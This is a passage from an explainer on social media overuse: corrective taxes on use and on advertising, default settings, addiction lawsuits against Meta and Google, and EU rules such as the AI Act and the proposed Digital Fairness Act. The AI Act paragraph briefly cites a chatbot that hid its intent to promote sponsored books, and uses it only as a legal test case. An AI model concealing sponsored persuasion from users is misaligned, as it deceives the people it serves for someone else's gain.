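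Better signals can probably bring a feed closer to what people say they want, but none of this evidence shows that their lives improve. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change in 2018, meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general wellbeing.

### Why do so few people use the controls they have?

Most people in the phone experiment set limits after the researchers guided them through the process. Most platforms and phones now offer similar tools, but Allcott and colleagues say that people rarely use them, partly because the tools are hard to find in settings menus. Apple's and Google's versions also let people override a limit immediately. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require regular prompts to set limits, or default limits that people can turn off.

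Defaults strongly affect which settings people use. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a Massachusetts court case, describes a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. If the two groups were similar, about 65% of people wanted to see like counts enough to change the setting, fewer than 1% wanted to hide them enough to do so, and the remaining third kept whatever Meta had chosen. The low opt-in rate therefore doesn't show that 99% of people were happy with like counts, though most users evidently didn't want Meta to hide them.

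Letting users choose their algorithm has the same problem. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of its algorithmic feed in 2022. Those who do choose may choose badly. In Schleef's experiment, the amount people paid for a better algorithm had little relation to how much they stood to gain from it.

Some workshop participants thought generative AI could help by letting users describe in their own words what they want to see. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would write a sentence. That doubt looks weaker now that more than a billion people type requests to chatbots every week.

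Individual controls don't help a student who stays on an app only because her classmates do. In The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), Benjamin Handel points out that companies can raise demand by making life without their product worse. Members of a group can solve this problem by acting together. In the American campaign "Wait Until 8th", parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. Each pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade at school have signed, so that no child has to be the only one without a phone.

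### How large should a corrective tax be?

Economists' standard remedy for overuse is a tax. Suppose an app is free and another hour of use costs nothing to provide. The government charges users t dollars an hour and returns the money to them. Person i acts on a marginal benefit that exceeds her true benefit by gᵢ. She stops when the benefit she acts on has fallen to t, so her last bit of use is truly worth t − gᵢ dollars an hour.

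If the tax rises slightly, she cuts her use by rᵢ hours per dollar, and gives up viewing worth rᵢ(t − gᵢ). This is a gain for her if gᵢ is larger than t. At the best tax, the gains and losses across all users cancel out:

Σ rᵢ(t − gᵢ) = 0, so t = Σ rᵢgᵢ / Σ rᵢ.

The best tax therefore equals the average internality, with each person weighted by how strongly she responds to the tax. People who don't change their behaviour in response don't affect this average, however large their internalities.

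Of four users of the video app from the earlier example, one feels a temptation of $2 an hour and watches for four hours a day, while the others feel none and watch for two. If all four respond equally to price, the best tax is 50 cents an hour. The tempted user's daily loss falls from $2 to about $1.13, but the other three now watch half an hour less than they should and lose about 13 cents each. The total loss falls only to $1.50 because everyone pays the same rate. If the tempted user responds half as strongly as the others, which seems plausible for someone who finds it hard to stop, the best tax falls to 29 cents.

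The tax's effect on welfare also depends on how the government uses the revenue. If the government shares the revenue from the 50-cent tax equally among the four people, each is 12.5 cents a day better off, but if it spends the money on something that doesn't benefit them, each is 87.5 cents a day worse off.

For the phone experiment, the formula gives a tax of $1.09 an hour, based on the lowest estimate of the average gap. A typical participant would pay about $850 a year to prevent overuse that costs her about $80. Refunding all the revenue would make the tax bearable on average, but heavy users would still subsidize light ones.

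### Would a tax on advertising change the product?

The best-known proposals tax advertising revenue instead of hours. In 2019, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. All three hoped to push platforms towards other business models, such as subscriptions.

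A tax on advertising revenue would weaken the incentive to make feeds compulsive mainly by getting platforms to switch to subscriptions. If a platform earns money only from advertisements, and making its feed more compulsive costs nothing, the same feed is the most profitable with or without a 50% tax. The tax would raise money without changing the feed. But suppose the platform could earn $60 a year per user from advertisements or $40 from subscriptions. A 20% tax leaves it $48 from advertisements, so it keeps them. A 50% tax leaves it $30, so it switches to subscriptions and no longer gains from longer sessions. People who won't pay a fee then lose the service, and in the Facebook experiment that hid advertisements, users seemed to mind advertisements much less than they would mind a fee.

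The main objection is that such a tax also applies to informative advertising. An optician who advertises cheap glasses pays the same rate as a betting company. By the formula above, advertising that corrects a buyer's undervaluation of a product has a negative internality and should be subsidized. If half of the purchases that advertising causes cost buyers $4 each and the other half benefit them by $4 each, the average harm is zero, so the best uniform tax is also zero and the harmful half goes untaxed. In Dai and Koh's model, a tax can reduce the harm from targeted persuasion but can't make buyers better off than they would be with no advertising.

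### What have courts and legislators done?

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first of thousands of similar suits to reach trial. A judge has refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

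Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion. Liability gives a company a reason to look for harm that it would otherwise profit from ignoring. But it works best when a product has seriously harmed an identifiable person. Overuse worth 22 cents a day is too small for one person to sue over, even though it adds up to billions of dollars a year across all users.

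The European Union relies more on regulation. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The chatbot that hid its intent to promote sponsored books might meet most of these conditions, but losing a few dollars' worth of enjoyment from an e-book is unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban therefore does not cover most of the small losses that make up the gap between demand and welfare.

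The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features broke this law, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). In November it issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, for repeatedly recommending potentially harmful videos on the same theme.

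On 11 November 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would ban manipulative interfaces for all traders, not just online platforms, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026).

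Article 17 of the proposal would require services to offer an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks that reward daily use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly because of the disruption to businesses and consumers. She works for a digital rights group and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. Meta's figures on like counts give both sides some support. Very few people may use an off switch, but turning the features off by default could annoy most users. Services could instead ask each user, after a few weeks of use, whether they want these features, with neither answer preselected.

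### What would a regulator have to prove?

| Rule | What someone must show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Careless design harmed this plaintiff | Internal research, and the plaintiff's health and use over time |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique changed a decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm | A randomised comparison with a neutral version, and the size of people's losses |
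| Digital Services Act | The platform did not properly assess a risk or reduce it effectively | What users see with and without the safeguard |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort choices | What people choose after a plain explanation |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A feature foreseeably encourages compulsive use and users can't easily disable it | Demand for limits with and without the feature |

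Longer sessions alone would not prove any of these. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed law counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore act against a design that keeps people scrolling even if they never buy anything.

Companies can also defend themselves with the wrong evidence. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok reported how many people used its safety tools, not whether the tools worked. It also counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules, although the risk came from repeated exposure to videos that broke none. A better measure would be how often users see a fifth video on the same theme, with and without a given safeguard. Only the platform can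 run that comparison, so regulators need access to its experiments at least as much as they need new prohibitions.

### The case against intervening

Apple, Google, TikTok and others have told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. This is partly true, since the Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms. But the Act doesn't cover every shop or game, and a ban may not deter much if enforcing it requires a long legal argument in each case.

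A deeper objection is that regulators would be choosing which of a person's wishes to respect. Sugden's doubts about ranking plans above impulses apply more strongly to governments than to economists, because governments can impose their ranking on people. This is a strong objection to a ban on infinite scroll but a weak one to an off switch, which leaves the choice to the user.

Regulators can also make mistakes even when the problem is real. In the light bulb experiment, many people undervalued efficient bulbs, but the main estimate was that banning the less efficient ones would have left buyers worse off. A regulator that judged feeds by a survey question or a wellbeing scale would also rely on a proxy, and companies would learn to score well on it.

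Finally, a rule that helps people who overuse a product can make everyone else worse off. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add more than an hour of daily use for 32% of participants, but very little for many others. Suppose that banning autoplay were worth 20 cents a day to each person in that 32% and cost everyone else 9 cents a day in convenience. The average gain would be less than a cent per person. If the inconvenience were 10 cents, the total loss would exceed the total gain. An off switch would let people who like autoplay keep it. But participants in the phone experiment underestimated how much they would use their phones, so some of the people who would benefit most from turning autoplay off would probably leave it on.
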